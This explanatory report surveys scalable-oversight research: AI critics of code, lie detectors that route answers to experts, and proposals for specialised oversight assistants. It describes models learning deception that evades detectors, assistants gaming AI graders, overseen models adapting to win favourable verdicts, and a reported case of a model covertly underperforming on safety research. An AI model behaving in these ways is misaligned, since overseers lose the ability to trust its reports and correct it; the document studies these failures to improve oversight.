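A reviewer who misses a flaw in an answer may still recognise it when somebody points it out. OpenAI tested this idea in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that comments on problems in code. The researchers trained it mainly on planted errors. Contractors added subtle bugs to programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They then rated critiques of the altered programs, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would be rated highly.

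The planted bugs helped because they gave the raters something definite to look for. On unaltered programs, raters agreed less about which critique was better, and critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On ChatGPT's own bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. A person had already caught each of these bugs once, so they were probably easier than average for people to find.

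#### Flaws found and flaws invented

Critics also report bugs that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more invented ones and more trivial complaints. To control this, they generated many candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest total of:

reward-model score + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus produces longer critiques. The researchers didn't know which setting would produce the best labels, because they would have had to run a separate training loop for each setting to find out.

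A team can still estimate how much reviewing time a longer critique adds. Suppose a short setting produces 100 comments on a batch of programs, 70 of them correct, and a long setting produces 250 comments, 100 of them correct. The long setting finds 30 more flaws, but reviewers have to check 150 more comments. At three minutes per comment, that is 15 minutes of checking for each additional flaw. This may be worthwhile when an unaided review takes 50 minutes, provided the reviewers reject the 120 additional false comments, since each one they accept can become a wrong label.

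When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted some but less often added their own. The resulting critiques were more complete than those contractors wrote alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's, so the contractors' main contribution was removing false claims.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, reviewers who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got similarly poor ratings. This gap may overstate how well the critic performed, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. The critiques may also have persuaded some reviewers that sound answers were flawed.

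Newer critic models write better reviews than a GPT-4 model from 2024, but persuasion is still a problem. In the studies by Rosset and colleagues and by Google DeepMind described earlier, people were more likely to agree with a model's verdict when they could read its reasons.

McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether labels made with a critic's help train a better model. They warn that critics may introduce consistent biases, which could do more harm in training than the scattered mistakes of unaided reviewers.

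### Lie detectors that route answers to experts

Another way to use scarce reviewers is to send them only the answers that look dishonest. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested this at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Their lie detector is a simple classifier applied to a language model's internal activity while the model processes an answer. Answers that score above a threshold go to an expensive, reliable labeller, and the rest go to a cheap labeller who may believe a plausible lie.

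The experiments used a set of 65,000 questions, each with some background facts, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the facts. No people did the labelling. The researchers simulated both labellers with fixed scores: 1 for a truthful answer, 2 for a lie the detector missed, and −1 for a lie it caught. Under the preference formula above, a missed lie beats the truth 73% of the time and a caught lie beats it 12% of the time. If the detector catches a share *t* of the lies, the share of comparisons that a lie wins is about:

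0.73 − 0.61*t*

This is 36% when the detector catches 60% of lies and 13% when it catches 99%. A lie the detector misses still does better than the truth, however good the detector is, so the labels never remove the incentive to lie undetected. Cundy and Gleave (2025) introduced the method in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* and found that it can produce either honest models or models whose deception goes undetected.

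#### Results by model size

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels and then trained language models of different sizes against it. When the detector caught 99% of the lies in the labelling data, 34% of the final answers from a model with 1 billion parameters were deceptive and undetected, compared with 14% from one with 405 billion. This decline with model size was clear whenever the detector caught at least 80% of lies, and weaker below that. They ran few experiments on the largest model.

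The trend is encouraging, but 14% is high. If the detector still caught 99% of lies, at most 1% of answers would be undetected lies, even if every answer were a lie. Its accuracy on the labelling data was therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the trained model's answers. Some of the 14% may be measurement error, because GPT-4o labelled which answers were deceptive. In Cundy and Gleave's study, its labels matched human judgements 91% of the time, and any honest answer it mislabelled would probably count as an undetected lie.

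#### When the detector's training data don't match

A detector saves expert time only if it rarely flags honest answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues set detectors to catch 90% of lies and measured how often the detectors flagged honest answers. The table applies these rates to a hypothetical batch of 10,000 answers, of which 500 are lies.

| Model and detector training data | Honest answers flagged | Lies caught | False alarms | Share of answers experts must read |
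|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, same dataset | 0.3% | 450 | 29 | 5% |
| Llama, different dataset (worst case) | 14% | 450 | 1,330 | 18% |
| Qwen, different dataset (worst case) | 67% | 450 | 6,365 | 68% |

A mismatch can also arise on a single task. A detector trained on text from other models flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's honest answers at its stricter settings. A loop changes the model every round, so a team would need to recheck the detector on newly labelled answers each time, as with any routing threshold.

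The researchers also tried rejecting every flagged answer without sending it to an expert. This produced about as much undetected deception as the full method and needed experts only to label the detector's training data. FAR.AI's summary recommends this approach when false alarms are rare. In one test, it worked about as well even when the detector flagged roughly half of the honest answers, but the researchers didn't measure how the training affected the model's other abilities.

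Because the labellers were simulated, the study can't show how much time real experts would save or whether the alarm would sway their judgement. The task was also fairly easy, because every lie contradicted facts in the conversation and a model could spot it just by reading the text. Lies that nobody can recognise from the text are harder to detect.

### The argument for specialised oversight assistants

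Reward models, critics and lie detectors are all specialised models that help people judge another model. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the research organisation Transluce, made a general case in 2026 for building many more of them. The argument has four premises:

1. People can't oversee AI systems by themselves for long, because errors become harder to spot as the systems improve. General chatbots will surpass people at oversight only when AI surpasses people generally, which is too late.
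2. Most oversight tasks are easier to verify than to solve.
3. AI systems produce enormous amounts of data about their own behaviour.
4. A model's skill at a task depends mainly on how much data and computing power go into training it for that task.

Steinhardt concludes that developers can train assistants that surpass people at overseeing AI without surpassing them at everything else. Such assistants could be fairly small, so organisations that don't build the most advanced models could train them too.

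#### Evidence for the premises

Finding a prompt that makes a chatbot give harmful advice is harder than verifying that the prompt works. There are countless prompts to try, but a person or another model can usually see when the resulting advice is harmful. Those judgements can help train a model to search for such prompts. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes "investigator agents", which Transluce trains to find situations in which a system fails, and Docent, a tool that turns a vague description of a behaviour into specific criteria.

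Verification is much harder when the search finds nothing. The prompts an investigator tries aren't a random sample of what users will ask, so if they reveal no problem, we can't put an upper bound on how often it occurs, as we could after a random audit that found none.

The claim about data is the easiest to accept. A single collection of transcripts in Docent can hold 400 million tokens (words or parts of words), and one open model with 70 billion parameters has 2.3 million neurons whose activity researchers can record. But these data are not labels, and they become useful for training only when there is a reliable way to score the assistant's conclusions.

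Transluce's best evidence that specialised training works comes from a task that a program can score. A model describes what makes a neuron active, and the program checks how well the description predicts the neuron's recorded activity. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters did better at this than GPT-4, which was probably at least ten times as large.

McAleese and colleagues estimated that a model without critique training would need about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to miss as few planted bugs as CriticGPT. Skywork's small reward model matched a committee of much larger models. All three comparisons show that specialised training can make up for size on a well-defined task, though two of the specialised models depended on human judgements. The general models in these comparisons are now old, so it is unclear whether specialised training still beats the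 best current ones.

#### Tasks that resist verification

One objection is that the most worrying failures are hard to verify. Expert programmers may not notice when a program passes its tests but doesn't do what its users wanted. It is also hard to tell whether a model is doing its best on safety research. According to Transformer, a publication on AI, OpenAI wrote when it released GPT-6 Astra that it would probably be unable to catch the model covertly underperforming, and one of its researchers worried that the model was already doing so on safety tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that the model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so.

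Steinhardt replies that such properties should break down into simpler ones that people or models can verify. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* turns this idea into a plan to write oversight questions as short computer programs. To test whether a model deliberately underperforms, for example, a program gives it the same tasks with and without a note that they are a safety evaluation. Another model rates the answers from 0 to 10, and the program reports whether the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the note.

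Transluce plans to produce about 100,000 such programs, mostly based on published experiments, and run each on about 10,000 inputs. An assistant would then learn to predict the results and to infer what kind of task produces a given result. Transluce argues that this training data can never be wrong, because each result comes from running the program.

That is true of the result but not of how people interpret it. The example program detects underperformance only if the underperformance depends on the note, and it relies on an AI grader that may misjudge the answers. Someone still has to decide whether the program measures the intended property, which is the same problem as writing a good labelling guide. The plan is to test in stages, starting with single tasks and small models, but there are no results yet.

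#### Graders that can be gamed

Another objection is that an assistant trained against an AI grader may learn to write explanations that convince the grader but are wrong. Steinhardt answers that the neuron descriptions are scored against recorded activity, not a grader's opinion. But he concedes that a language model turns each description into predictions, so an assistant can score higher by writing in a way that suits that model. He thinks this probably happens to some extent.

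He adds that the higher-scoring descriptions also looked better when researchers compared a few of them with human-written ones, but spot checks by the developers are weak evidence. In a stronger test, people would use each description to predict the neuron's activity on new text, without knowing who or what wrote the description.

#### Overseen models that adapt

The hardest objection is that a model trained on an assistant's verdicts may learn to get favourable verdicts without behaving better. A capable enough model might do this even if the assistant grades better than any person. Developers could avoid the problem by using assistants only for audits, but they would lose much of the benefit.

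Steinhardt hopes that a sufficiently powerful overseer would catch such behaviour, and suggests that developers could rely less on rewarding and penalising answers. For example, they could trace an unwanted behaviour to the training data that caused it and correct the data. He also expects overseers to be easier to trust than the systems they oversee, because overseers can be much smaller.

The hope about powerful overseers depends on grading skill being enough, and the objection is that it may not be. The lie-detector experiments are the most direct evidence on this question, and their results are mixed. Larger models ended up deceiving less, but some deception remained that the detector didn't catch. A cautious team would therefore keep at least one checking method out of training, for the same reason that it keeps a reference set.

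### What people can check when the helper is better

A reviewer who is worse than an AI critic at finding flaws can still confirm particular flaws that the critic reports. If the critic reports that a program crashes on an empty file, the reviewer can run it on one. The number of confirmed flaws is a lower bound on the total. If the critic reports nothing, the reviewer learns little, because there may be flaws that neither can find.

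Oversight is often limited by expert time. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that people could eventually understand most individual actions of an AI system, but that this would take far too long to do for every action. Suppose a team has 1,000 expert hours to check 100,000 outputs. It can spend 36 seconds on each output, or 10 hours on each of 100 outputs chosen at random. If 36 seconds is too short to judge an output, checking all of them produces unreliable labels. Checking the sample thoroughly produces 100 good labels, and if the experts find no failures, the overall failure rate is probably below 3%.

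That limit is useful for common failures but not for rare, serious ones. If 1 output in 10,000 has a hidden, dangerous flaw, the batch contains about 10 of them, and a random sample of 100 has only about a 1% chance of including one. A helper that picks out suspicious outputs can improve those odds, but the random sample is still needed to estimate how many failures the helper misses.

Teams can also measure whether a helper makes reviewers more accurate. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) proposes testing this on tasks that specialists can do but that neither non-specialists nor the AI system can do alone. Non-specialists work with the AI system, and the specialists' answers serve as what this report calls the blind reference set, showing whether the combination succeeds.

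The design works only while somebody can do the task without the helper. Beyond that point, a team can use tasks whose answers become known later, such as predicting the result of an experiment before it is run. It can also plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch with the helper. But the team has to understand each error it plants, so the catch rate may not apply to mistakes that nobody on the team would recognise.
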